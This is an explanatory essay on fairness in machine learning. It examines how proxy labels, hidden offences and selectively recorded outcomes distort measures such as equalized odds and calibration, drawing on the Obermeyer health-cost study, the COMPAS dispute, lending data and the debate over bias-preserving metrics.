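American health systems use the algorithm to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict each patient's total cost in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified for the programme any patient who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

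Obermeyer and colleagues tested calibration, which here means that Black and white patients with the same score have the same average outcome. They tested it once with cost as the outcome and once with health, measured by the number of active chronic conditions and by laboratory results.

The algorithm came close to passing when judged on cost but clearly failed when judged on health. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

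The two results differ because the hospital's Black patients generated lower costs than equally ill white patients. The difference was $1,801 a year among people with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. Given the cost difference, Obermeyer and colleagues write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". They cite earlier research on possible causes of the difference, including poor transport, the demands of work and child care, low trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

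### Who would qualify under a different label

To estimate how many Black patients the algorithm passed over, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not use this procedure to select patients, because it depends on illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm predicts.

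In a more practical experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the label. They trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and tested them on patients held back from training. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
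|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on the label it was trained to predict. The cost model is the best of the three at finding expensive patients and the worst at finding patients with chronic illness, so a hospital that judged the models by cost would choose the one that selects the fewest Black patients. The model trained to predict illness nearly doubles the Black share of selected patients, but that share is still well below the 46.5% in the simulation.

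Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each band of scores. Enrolling the same number of patients, but choosing those with the worst predicted health, would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, the company then replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, without changes to the input data or training process and without a fairness constraint.

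### What equalized odds would have reported

Obermeyer and colleagues did not compare error rates, so applying their findings to equalized odds is an inference. Suppose an auditor labels as positive every patient whose cost is in the top 3%. A model that predicted this label perfectly would satisfy equalized odds, like the copier in the hiring example, but it would still miss patients who were very ill and had received little care.

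The real algorithm was imperfect and might have failed the test, but probably in a misleading direction. The hospital's Black patients were sicker on average than its white patients, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, and cost more, at $8,442 a year against $7,540. If they were also more likely to be in the top 3% by cost, a calibrated but imperfect score would tend to be higher for Black patients than for white patients with the same label. McNamara's model of reoffending produced this pattern for African Americans. Because patients benefit from being selected, the algorithm would appear in the audit to favour Black patients, and closing the gap could mean offering help to fewer of them.

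Whether a label is a proxy depends on what the decision is for. An insurer that used the algorithm's score only to set its budget would have no label bias to correct, because cost is the outcome it would need to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice of label, since the programme aims partly to reduce costs. But they cite evidence that such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, which makes avoidable cost or illness a better target.

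### Rearrest and the COMPAS dispute

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending on a scale from 1 to 10. In May 2016, ProPublica compared these scores with later arrests in Broward County, counting a score of 5 or more as high risk. Among people who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as high risk. Among people who were rearrested, the figures were 72% and 52%. The equalized odds gap was therefore 22 points, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

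Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, and other critics replied that unequal error rates do not show racial bias. They argued that a risk score should be calibrated and its high-risk ratings equally reliable for each group, and COMPAS met both requirements. This dispute led to the proofs that calibration conflicts with equalized odds. Some people took the proofs to mean that the gap in error rates was merely a by-product of the groups' different reoffending rates.

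Both sides tested COMPAS against rearrest, a proxy that leaves out reoffenders the police never catch. Fogliato and colleagues review the evidence that arrest misstates offending. This evidence is strongest for drug crime. In surveys, white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that differences in policing are not a major factor in the racial gap in arrests.

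Fogliato and colleagues call people who reoffend without being arrested "hidden recidivists". If the police catch a smaller share of white reoffenders, more of the hidden recidivists are white, and arrest records understate how likely white defendants are to reoffend.

### How hidden offences change the gap

Fogliato and colleagues apply their limits on true error rates to COMPAS. In their sensitivity analysis, they suppose that a given share of white defendants reoffended without being caught, but do not assume which ones. In the main version, they also assume that nobody is arrested for a crime they did not commit and that the records for Black defendants are complete. They call these two assumptions implausible and use them to simplify the presentation. The second can be relaxed by treating the share of uncaught reoffenders as the excess among white defendants over Black defendants.

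A rough calculation with rounded figures illustrates the method. Of 1,000 white defendants, about 390 have a recorded rearrest. COMPAS rated 203 of those 390 and 140 of the other 610 as high risk. The recorded rearrest rate is about 12 percentage points higher for Black defendants, so the true reoffending rates would be equal if 120 of these 1,000 white defendants had reoffended without a recorded rearrest.

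The true error rates depend on how many of the 120 people COMPAS had rated as high risk, as with the overlooked applicants in the hiring example. The table compares the results with the rates for Black defendants, which are a TPR of 72% and an FPR of 45%.

| Hidden white reoffenders rated high risk | TPR, white | FPR, white | TPR difference | FPR difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels only | 52% | 23% | 20 points | 22 points |
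| None of 120 | 40% | 29% | 32 points | 16 points |
| 40 of 120 | 48% | 20% | 24 points | 25 points |
| 62 of 120 | 52% | 16% | 20 points | 29 points |
| All 120 | 63% | 4% | 9 points | 41 points |

The fourth row is what one would expect if the police missed white reoffenders at random.

The equalized odds gap is at least about 24 points for every division of the 120, compared with the recorded 22. This counts against the view that different reoffending rates explain the gap, since the calculation makes those rates equal. Fogliato and colleagues likewise report disparities larger than the recorded ones for most divisions.

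They also prove that hidden offences cannot shrink both differences at once. The FPR difference narrows only if COMPAS rated fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders as high risk, while the TPR difference narrows only if it rated more than 52% of them that way.

Changing the number of hidden reoffenders does not remove the gap either. Even if all 140 high-risk white defendants without a rearrest had reoffended, and nobody else without a rearrest had, the TPR for white defendants would rise only to 65%, still below the 72% for Black defendants. Equalizing the FPR would take about 300 hidden reoffenders per 1,000 white defendants, all rated as low risk, and the TPR for white defendants would then fall to about 29%. ProPublica's finding of unequal error rates therefore holds under this kind of label bias, although the exact size of the gap changes.

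### Calibration depends more on the label

The finding that COMPAS was calibrated is more fragile. Fogliato and colleagues used a regression to check whether race still predicts the outcome once the score is known. If 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, COMPAS could fail this test, depending on their scores. At about 7%, it would fail regardless of their scores. A second test compared reoffending rates at each score. COMPAS would fail it with only 20 hidden reoffenders if all of them had a score of 8.

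Accounting for label bias can also erase or reverse a measured disparity. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from the records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006 and tested it on 55,031 of them. When judged by rearrest, the score overestimated the risk of white offenders. But if at least 3% of white offenders had reoffended without being caught, the score could have been calibrated, and if more than 13% had, it could have been underestimating their risk. In a second test, calibration required the police to have missed only 6.9% of white reoffenders. An official would need to know whether the police had missed that many before lowering white offenders' scores to correct the recorded error.

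An auditor can compare the threshold from this analysis with outside evidence, such as surveys of self-reported offences. But without further assumptions, the range of possible results can be too wide to use. For example, COMPAS has an AUC of 0.69 for white defendants. AUC measures how well a score ranks people, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. With 12% hidden reoffenders, the true AUC could be between 0.51 and 0.84. The extremes require every hidden reoffender to have a very low or very high score, which Fogliato and colleagues consider unlikely.

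Stronger assumptions narrow the range, but they may be wrong. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which developed software for such analyses, reproduced the COMPAS limits and warned that unrealistic assumptions can give "a false sense of security". The assumption about false arrests is questionable. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, give the example of police who are more likely to decide unfairly that members of minorities have broken their parole. This adds false positive labels for the minority, which the main version of the analysis leaves out. Hidden offences in both groups also weaken the conclusions. Fogliato and colleagues show that an auditor then needs limits on the number of hidden offences in each group, and on how the score rated the people who committed them, to tell whether the true gap is larger than the recorded one.

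One of their experiments supports using fairness criteria even on arrest records. They trained two models to satisfy equal opportunity on the COMPAS data, one with the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues. They compared these with COMPAS and an ordinary model, setting cut-offs so that each rated about 30% of defendants as high risk. With up to 20% hidden reoffenders, neither COMPAS nor the ordinary model could have had equal true error rates. Both fairness-constrained models could have had equal rates once the hidden share exceeded 8%, though this does not establish that they did.

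### Students with two labels

Many other decisions depend on proxy labels. Obermeyer and colleagues mention that measures of hospital quality based on readmissions penalize hospitals with poor patients. Yeom and Tschantz describe a university that wants students who will succeed and trains a model on graduation within six years. Few data sets in these fields include a better label for comparison.

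Lenders and Calders (2023) created a dataset with both fair and biased labels for *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*. They started with public records of high school students, which contain exam results and details such as study time, alcohol consumption and how often each student goes out. The fair label was whether the student passed the exam. To get a biased label, they asked volunteers to predict the students' grades from short profiles.

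Lenders (2024) describes in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* how each volunteer saw eight student profiles, ranked the students and predicted their grades. Some volunteers first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school, such as the profiles of two boys with low grades and a girl with a high grade. In a pilot study that varied only the sex on eight profiles, people predicted lower grades for some profiles when the student was presented as a boy. To create the biased labels, Lenders marked the two students each volunteer ranked lowest as failing and the two ranked highest as passing.

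| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 84.3% | 80.8% |
| Passed according to the biased label | 75.7% | 57.9% |
| Passed the exam and have a biased label of "pass" (TPR) | 85.0% | 69.7% |
| Failed the exam but have a biased label of "pass" (FPR) | 25.4% | 8.5% |

The first two rows are shares of all students, the third is a share of those who passed the exam, and the fourth is a share of those who failed it. The biased labels widen the difference in pass rates from 3.5 points to about 18. A model that reproduced the biased labels exactly would have an equalized odds gap of zero when measured against those labels and about 17 points when measured against the exam results.

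These mistakes follow a pattern that a model could learn. Students who studied for less than two hours made up 32% of all students but 59% of those who passed the exam and were wrongly labelled as failing. Boys who studied this little were especially likely to have a wrong label. This resembles the career-break example, except that the volunteers also labelled some girls who had failed as passing. Many simulations flip labels at random and in only one direction, which would miss both the pattern and the fact that the errors run in both directions.

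The two labels lead to different conclusions about which fairness methods work. Lenders found that some methods that did well on the biased labels, by the usual standard of improving fairness with little loss of accuracy, did not do well on the exam results. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) trained neural networks on the biased labels using several methods at different strengths, and averaged the results over five splits of the data. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the exam results. The methods that looked better by the usual standard did worse on the exam results, so a developer with only the biased labels would tend to choose the wrong one.

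*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) found the same problem when testing a method that lets developers write their assumptions about label bias into the model as a short program. When scored against the exam results, this method had a higher F1 score (which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the TPR) than the other bias-reducing methods. It also came close to the real difference in pass rates between boys and girls. The other methods wrongly appeared to perform better when scored against the biased labels. The experiment assumed that developers know how often the labels are wrong, which they seldom do, and this gave the new method an advantage.

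This evidence comes from one data set of 856 students. The volunteers came from social media and survey exchanges, so they may judge differently from teachers or employers. *ABCFair* measured several criteria, including equal TPR and equal FPR, but did not report a combined result for equalized odds. Exam results are a fairer label, but Lenders notes that they can still reflect unequal help from families and tutors.

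### Labels close to the true outcome

The objection to equalized odds is much weaker when the recorded label is nearly always right. For example, suppose a model that looks for cancer in scans is tested against biopsy results. In one demographic group, it flags 180 of the 200 patients whose biopsies found cancer, a TPR of 90%, but pathologists missed another 4 cases. The true TPR is 88.2% if the model also missed all 4, and 90.2% if it flagged them all. If the pathologists missed no cases in the other group, the measured TPR difference between the groups would be off by less than 2 points. In the COMPAS calculation, by contrast, the true TPR for white defendants could be anywhere from 40% to 63%.

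With labels this accurate, a large gap in error rates is evidence about the model, and Yeom and Tschantz's argument for equalized odds applies. By the same reasoning, exam results are a better label than a teacher's forecast. Violent offences are also a better label for a risk score than all offences, if the limited evidence on policing is right.

This defence doesn't hold for a whole field, because label quality varies within it. Medicine uses biopsy results as labels, but it also uses the cost label that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* adds that medical records often miss illness in people who receive poor care or struggle to get any. A biopsy label is reliable only for patients whose doctors ordered a biopsy. If developers count everyone else as healthy, the label misses cancer in the groups with the least access to doctors, much as arrest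 records miss offences.

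## Outcomes recorded only for people who were selected

Lenders have the same problem with missing outcomes as hospitals do with biopsies. A bank's labels for whether its borrowers repaid are usually accurate, but nobody learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

A lender therefore cannot compute the TPR or FPR of its decisions for all applicants. If it calculates them from its own loans, both rates are 100% in every group, because it approved everyone in that data. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that the TPR gap among accepted people is always zero, regardless of whom the lender rejected.

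### A gap missing from the lender's records

Testing a new model on old loans can also mislead a lender. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 would repay and 400 would default. Loan officers approved 700 people in A but held B to a higher standard and approved only 250. The table shows which applicants a new model would approve.

| | A, applicants | A, approved by model | B, applicants | B, approved by model |
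|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, got a loan | 500 | 400 | 200 | 160 |
| Would repay, turned down | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| Would default, got a loan | 200 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Would default, turned down | 200 | 8 | 350 | 14 |

The lender has outcomes only for the people who got a loan. Among them, the model has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, so the equalized odds gap is zero. Among all applicants, the FPR is 12% for A and 6% for B, and the TPR is 70% for A (420 of 600) and 40% for B (240 of 600), so the real gap is 30 points.

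The model approves the same share of A and B within each row. It approves 80% of the good applicants who got loans but only 20% of those the officers turned down, perhaps because it relies on many of the features the officers used. The officers had turned down one sixth of A's good applicants and two thirds of B's, so the lower rate applies to a much larger share of B's good applicants.

### Residual unfairness

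Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied what happens when a company adjusts a model to satisfy equal opportunity or equalized odds on such records, then applies it to everyone. They call the disparity that remains "residual unfairness". For the TPR, it equals

(A's TPR among all applicants − A's TPR in the records) − (B's TPR among all applicants − B's TPR in the records).

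In the example, this is (70 − 80) − (40 − 80), or 30 points. The records overstate the model's performance for both groups, but by much more for B.

Kallus and Zhou give conditions under which an adjusted model again disadvantages group B, the group that faced harsher screening. Under the strongest condition, good applicants on record score lower than good applicants overall in group A, but higher in group B. Every model adjusted to have equal TPRs on these records then either disadvantages B or, at best, treats the groups equally. This condition rarely fits lending, since a sensible lender picks higher-scoring applicants from both groups. A weaker condition is enough if the cut-offs fall within a certain range of scores. Throughout that range, the TPR must drop more for B than for A when it is measured on all applicants instead of only those on record.

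This disadvantage can arise even when the old decisions included no deliberate penalty. In a simulation by Kallus and Zhou, the lender approved each of 100,000 applicants with a probability equal to their real chance of repaying. One group typically had fewer bank accounts and more missed payments. Adjusting a model to give both groups the same TPR on the approved loans, at any value from 58% to 95%, disadvantaged that group among all applicants.

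Conversely, even severe discrimination leaves no residual gap if it depends on group membership alone. Approving 70% of A and 25% of B by lottery, for example, would distort the error rates no more than losing files at random. Residual unfairness arises only when selection also depends on other features, and which group it disadvantages depends on those features. When Kallus and Zhou removed the tenth of cardholders with the lowest incomes from a credit card dataset, the adjusted models disadvantaged younger people. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the models disadvantaged older people.

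Their main experiment used records from stop-and-frisk, a New York police programme of stopping and searching pedestrians. They trained a model to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon was innocent, and adjusted it to have equal error rates across five racial groups. They estimated its error rates for the city's population by giving more weight to stops of people from groups and precincts that the police had stopped less often. The first row of the table gives the error rates in the stop records, and the other rows give estimates for the city.

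| | Innocent people targeted, equal opportunity | Innocent people targeted, equalized odds | Weapon carriers missed, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every group, in the stop records | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| White, citywide | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| Black, citywide | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| Black Hispanic, citywide | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| White Hispanic, citywide | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Other, citywide | 16% | 17% | 18% |

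Under equalized odds, the model would wrongly target a smaller share of innocent people among white people than in any other group, and it would miss more white weapon carriers. These estimates depend on Kallus and Zhou's strong assumption that people of the same race in the same precinct are alike whether or not the police stopped them, even in the features that officers recorded as reasons for suspicion.

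Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, found a similar problem in lending, using 7,414 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They simulated approvals and defaults so they would know every applicant's outcome. They then compared predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and other applicants. For all the methods they tried, the disparity looked smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants.

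### Bias reversal

Rambachan and Roth (2020) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that if past decision-makers held a group to a higher standard, its selected members may look so good that a model trained on the selected people favours the group. They call this "bias reversal".

For example, suppose many applicants to a company, from two groups A and B, have identical files. In each group, half interview well, and 80% of those would do well in the job. The other half interview badly, and 40% of those would do well. A manager hires everyone in group A but only the good interviewees in group B. Nobody records how the interviews went, so a model sees only each applicant's file and group. Its predictions depend on which label it is trained to predict and which applicants are in its training data.

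| What the model predicts | People in the training data | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does well in the job | Those hired | 60% | 80% |
| Gets hired | All applicants | 100% | 50% |
| Gets hired and does well | All applicants | 60% | 40% |

The real chance of doing well is 60% in both groups. A model trained on the performance of people who were hired overrates B, and a company that required a 70% chance would hire all of these B applicants and none from A. A model that predicts the manager's decisions or treats every rejected applicant as a failure inherits the bias.

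Rambachan and Roth prove that these patterns hold generally when outcomes exist only for selected people, the decision-maker applies a different standard to one group, and the decision-maker also uses relevant information missing from the data. They assume that outcomes are recorded without bias, which may not be true of the arrest data discussed earlier. The theorem compares models trained on more and less biased decisions but does not establish that any of them is fair. If the model cannot use group membership or infer it from other features, the effect on the gap between groups can change direction.

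They illustrated the result with stop-and-frisk searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people from 2008 to 2013. They first predicted who was carrying contraband from the officer's stated reason for each stop and other features. Then they set a different search threshold for each race and deleted the search results for people whose predicted risk fell below it, as if those searches had never happened. They always kept half of the searches, but the share that were of Black people ranged from 80% to 95%. Finally, they retrained the models without the officers' reasons.

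As the simulated police became more biased against Black people, the model that predicted contraband from the remaining searches placed fewer Black people in the riskier half. The models that predicted whether someone would be searched, or would be searched and found with contraband, placed more Black people there. Rambachan and Roth built the bias into the data, so the simulation confirms the mechanism but does not measure how common it is.

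Residual unfairness and bias reversal come from different kinds of screening, so they can occur together. If officers judged applicants by features in the files, B's borrowers have unusually strong files. Tests on them overstate how many good B applicants the model would approve, so the adjusted cut-off for B is too strict. If officers judged by something outside the files, B's borrowers are better than their files suggest, and the model scores other B applicants too generously. The lender cannot tell from its records alone which effect is larger.

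One audit found a pattern that resembles reversal. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from an American financial technology company, whose model underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. Coots and colleagues attribute the resulting differences in profit to poor calibration, which the company could correct by including race and gender in the model. Leaving out those features could produce such errors even without biased selection, so the audit is weak evidence of reversal.

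### When decisions create the next labels

Once a model makes the decisions, it also determines which outcomes are available to train its successor. Mistakes that lead to approval are therefore more likely to be corrected than mistakes that lead to rejection. Suppose a lender profits from any applicant with at least a 70% chance of repaying. If its model estimates an 80% chance for applicants whose real chance is 60%, the lender approves them and learns of the error from their defaults. If the model estimates a 60% chance for applicants whose real chance is 80%, the lender rejects them and gets no repayment data that would reveal the error.

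Bias reversal should therefore fade when a company retrains its model on the people the model selected, since the company would soon see how the overrated applicants perform. This retraining doesn't correct unwarranted rejections, because the company never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, prove that a fixed cut-off rule can be the best possible on the data it generates while excluding people a lender would profit from accepting. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) shows that if a flawed rule makes no errors on the people it accepts, learning methods that update a rule only after observed errors never reach the best rule. Kilbertus and colleagues propose rules that give uncertain applicants some chance of acceptance, so that their outcomes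 can inform later decisions.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (May 2026) develops this approach for populations that change in response to decisions. Its method, SELLF, trains a decision rule together with a second model that predicts the missing labels. The second model learns from accepted people, with more weight on those who resemble rejected ones. SELLF penalizes the decision rule when the gap calculated with the predicted labels exceeds half the permitted amount, and the other half allows for errors in those labels. Another penalty discourages the rule from making accepted and rejected people too different, which encourages it to approve some riskier applicants.

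One test simulated lenders whose applicants had credit scores from 1 to 10. A score rose by one after repayment, fell by one after default and stayed the same after a rejection. Each lender started with 1,000 units of money and aimed for a TPR gap of at most 5 percentage points.

| Method | Labels available | TPR gap | Money accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, which only maximizes reward | Accepted applicants | 38 points | 1,625 |
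| POCAR, with a fairness penalty | Accepted applicants | 37 points | 1,627 |
| POCAR, with a fairness penalty | All applicants | 5 points | 1,157 |
| SELLF | Accepted applicants | 3 points | 1,246 |
| SELLF, with some outright rejections | Accepted applicants | 5 points | 1,326 |

The fairness penalty in POCAR had almost no effect when it was computed only on accepted applicants, because their TPR gap is always zero. SELLF did about as well as the version of POCAR given every label, and earned more. But SELLF's profit of 246 was about 60% less than the 625 earned by the method that did not account for fairness.

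SELLF also matched the fully informed method in a simulation of school admissions, which used a different fairness measure. Both methods missed the target, with a gap of 12 points. None of these tests measured equalized odds. The theory requires that anyone the lender might reject also had some chance of acceptance earlier, and a lender with a strict minimum score does not meet this requirement. The test in the last row of the table relaxes it by rejecting everyone whose chance of approval is below 25%. The simulated lender also trained for 500,000 steps, whereas a real one would have to learn from actual loans and defaults.

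### Randomized acceptance

The most direct remedy is to approve some applicants at random. In the lending example, suppose the lender gave loans to a random 10% of the people its officers had turned down. Of these 105 extra loans, 50 would be repaid and 55 would default. On average, 40 of the repaid loans would be to people in group B, and the new model would have approved 8 of those 40 borrowers. Counting each extra borrower ten times recovers the row of 400 good applicants in the table, and with it B's true TPR of 40%.

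*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a real trial by Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Of 39,579 loans approved in the usual way, 39% went bad, meaning the customer fell behind for at least three consecutive months. Of 1,967 loans approved at random, 66% went bad, which is about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary loans would have produced. Defaults can also harm borrowers by damaging their credit records.

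Even a trial of this size gives only rough estimates of error rates. About 670 of the random borrowers repaid. If they were split evenly between two groups and the TPR was about 70%, the margin of error for the TPR gap would be around 7 points. It would be larger if one group were small.

A lender can reduce the cost by randomizing approvals only near the cut-off, but then it learns nothing about applicants further below it. Those applicants may include most of a group the lender has always screened harshly.

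### Other records and stated assumptions

Some rejected applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may record whether they repaid. Using these records costs less than a trial, but repayment to another lender is only a proxy for the missing label, and there is no such record for people whom every lender rejected. In the Monedo data, filling in missing labels from credit bureau scores gave slightly worse results than ignoring rejected applicants.

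Assuming labels for rejected applicants can do more damage than leaving them out. When Kozodoi and colleagues labelled every rejected applicant as bad, their model's AUC on the random loans was 0.67, compared with 0.80 for a model trained without those applicants. Their own method labels only the rejected applicants whose outcomes it can predict most confidently, and it raised the AUC to 0.82. They found that using rejected applicants' files to estimate a model's performance brought larger benefits. They did not compare demographic groups. Using these files requires the lender to store data on people it turned away, which raises privacy concerns.

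Coston and colleagues instead estimate each rejected applicant's risk from accepted applicants with similar features. This works if the files contain everything that influenced both the decision and repayment. The reweighting that Kallus and Zhou used on the police data depends on a similar assumption, and bias reversal occurs precisely when that assumption fails.

An auditor who doubts the assumption can calculate a range for each group's TPR. In the example, the lender can run its new model on the old files and find that the model would approve 28 of the 300 rejected applicants in A and 94 of the 750 in B. Suppose outside evidence suggests that 100 of the rejected applicants in A and 400 in B would repay, but not which ones. The same kind of limits as for hidden reoffenders then put A's TPR between 66.7% and 71.3%, and B's between 26.7% and 42.3%. The gap is therefore at least 24 points,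 although it is zero in the lender's records.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, calculate such ranges for TPR, FPR and other measures. The analyst states how much more likely people without loans are to default than borrowers with the same recorded features. The paper applies the method to 372,346 applications to the Commonwealth Bank, about a third of which led to loans. Among borrowers, a risk score's average squared error was 24% larger for those below the median income than for those above it. This disparity could disappear among all applicants only if those without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers.

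The score's ability to rank people by risk was much less certain. Its AUC among borrowers was 0.64, but if people without loans could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the AUC among all applicants could range from 0.58 to 0.71. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that any model could achieve.

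The lender can still check demographic parity, which does not require outcome data. In the lending example, the new model would approve 46.8% of A and 26.4% of B. That difference would give the lender a reason to investigate the model even though it satisfied equalized odds on existing loans, but the difference alone would not prove the model unfair.

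## Is it unfair to preserve the disparities in the labels?

Even complete and accurate repayment records would not show whether a 20-point difference in approval rates between two groups is unfair. Equalized odds allows the difference if it comes from a difference in the groups' repayment rates, whereas demographic parity never allows it. To choose between the two criteria, a lender has to decide which existing disparities its decisions may preserve.

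Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, argue that with many popular fairness metrics, users take a position on this question without noticing. They divide metrics into those that preserve existing disparities and those that do not, and place equalized odds in the first group.

### Bias preserving and bias transforming metrics

A fairness metric is bias preserving if a model that reproduces the recorded labels perfectly always satisfies it. Equalized odds is bias preserving because such a model has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% in every group. Demographic parity is bias transforming, meaning that such a model can fail it, because the model's rate of positive predictions in each group equals that group's recorded base rate, and these base rates may differ.

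Wachter and colleagues applied this test to 20 metrics from a 2018 review by Verma and Rubin. They counted 13 as bias preserving, but marked two of these as conditional in their table. One bars a model from using a protected attribute such as race or sex, and the other requires that its predictions stay the same when only that attribute changes. A model that reproduces the labels perfectly satisfies these two metrics only if it can predict every label without the attribute.

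For decisions about people, Wachter and colleagues prefer a bias transforming metric, conditional demographic parity. It requires groups to have equal selection rates among people who share a chosen characteristic, such as a salary above a certain level. Equalized odds has the same form, with the recorded label as the chosen characteristic. In their view, a company that adopts equalized odds has decided that the label justifies different treatment, often without discussing whether it does.

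### Why the status quo is not neutral

Wachter and colleagues begin with the grades that English students received in 2020, when the pandemic prevented final exams. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that fitted each school's grades to its past results. Strong students at weak schools received lower grades than they deserved, which disproportionately affected poorer and ethnic minority students. After a public outcry, the authorities raised grades to match teachers' predictions. This removed the cap on individual students' grades but did not address why some schools had worse results.

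A recorded disparity can be unjust in two ways. The record may be wrong, as when managers mark qualified women as unqualified. Or it may correctly describe a difference that earlier injustice produced, as when students at poorly funded schools learn less. Wachter and colleagues use "bias" for both, but more accurate labels would correct only the first.

Studies have found both biased assessments and unfair treatment that worsens performance. In one American study, university scientists rated an applicant for a laboratory job as less competent, and offered a lower salary, when the same résumé had a woman's name instead of a man's. Labels from such assessments would be wrong. In a 1974 experiment, interviewers sat further from Black candidates, made more speech errors and ended the interviews sooner. When white candidates received the same treatment, they became more nervous and performed worse.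 So even an accurate record of Black candidates' performance would include the effect of the interviewers' behaviour.

Wachter and colleagues conclude that keeping the status quo is a moral choice, and they argue that European law can require a company to justify it. They make a convincing case for requiring a justification, but they do not establish that every recorded disparity is unjust, and they exempt disparities that people have examined and found acceptable.

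### Permitting a copy is not requiring one

Equalized odds permits a model that copies the labels exactly, but does not require it. It also permits a model that rejects everyone, as well as imperfect models. McNamara's theorem shows that if an imperfect model satisfies equalized odds and predicts better than chance, its selection rates differ between groups by less than the recorded base rates do. Wachter and colleagues write that blind use of the criterion "locks in" historical biases, but training, not the criterion, pushes a model to copy the labels, because it rewards agreement with them. They acknowledge that the same argument applies to models trained with no fairness requirement.

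They focus on the perfect copy because developers look for the most accurate model that satisfies a metric, and a copy is the best possible result of that search. The company did this when it chose the copier over the correct model because the copier's recorded accuracy was 100%. But it would have made the same choice without equalized odds. The fair complaint is that equalized odds allowed the copier, which demographic parity would have ruled out.

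The term "bias preserving" can also understate the harm. Equalized odds and equal opportunity are both classified as bias preserving. In the example where managers overlook qualified people in group B, equal opportunity tolerates the managers' mistakes but still permits the correct model, while equalized odds rules that model out.

### Metrics that differ for imperfect models

Few models come close to reproducing their labels, and bias preserving metrics differ widely in their effects on models that make errors. The table shows three of these metrics, for recorded base rates of 50% in group A and 30% in group B. The first and third rows give the share of each group that the model selects, and the second gives average scores.

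| Requirement | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| Calibration | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Equally reliable predictions, with 80% of positive and 80% of negative predictions correct | 50% | 16.7% | 33.3 points |

Equalized odds narrows the recorded difference, calibration reproduces it and the third requirement widens it. In the third row, the share of positive predictions that are correct plus the share of negative predictions that are correct, minus one, is 0.6. The difference in base rates equals the difference in selection rates multiplied by 0.6, so a 20-point difference in base rates gives a 33.3-point difference in selection rates. Yeom and Tschantz prove more generally that this requirement, which they call predictive parity, sets no useful limit on the difference in selection rates.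 A model can satisfy it while selecting almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other.

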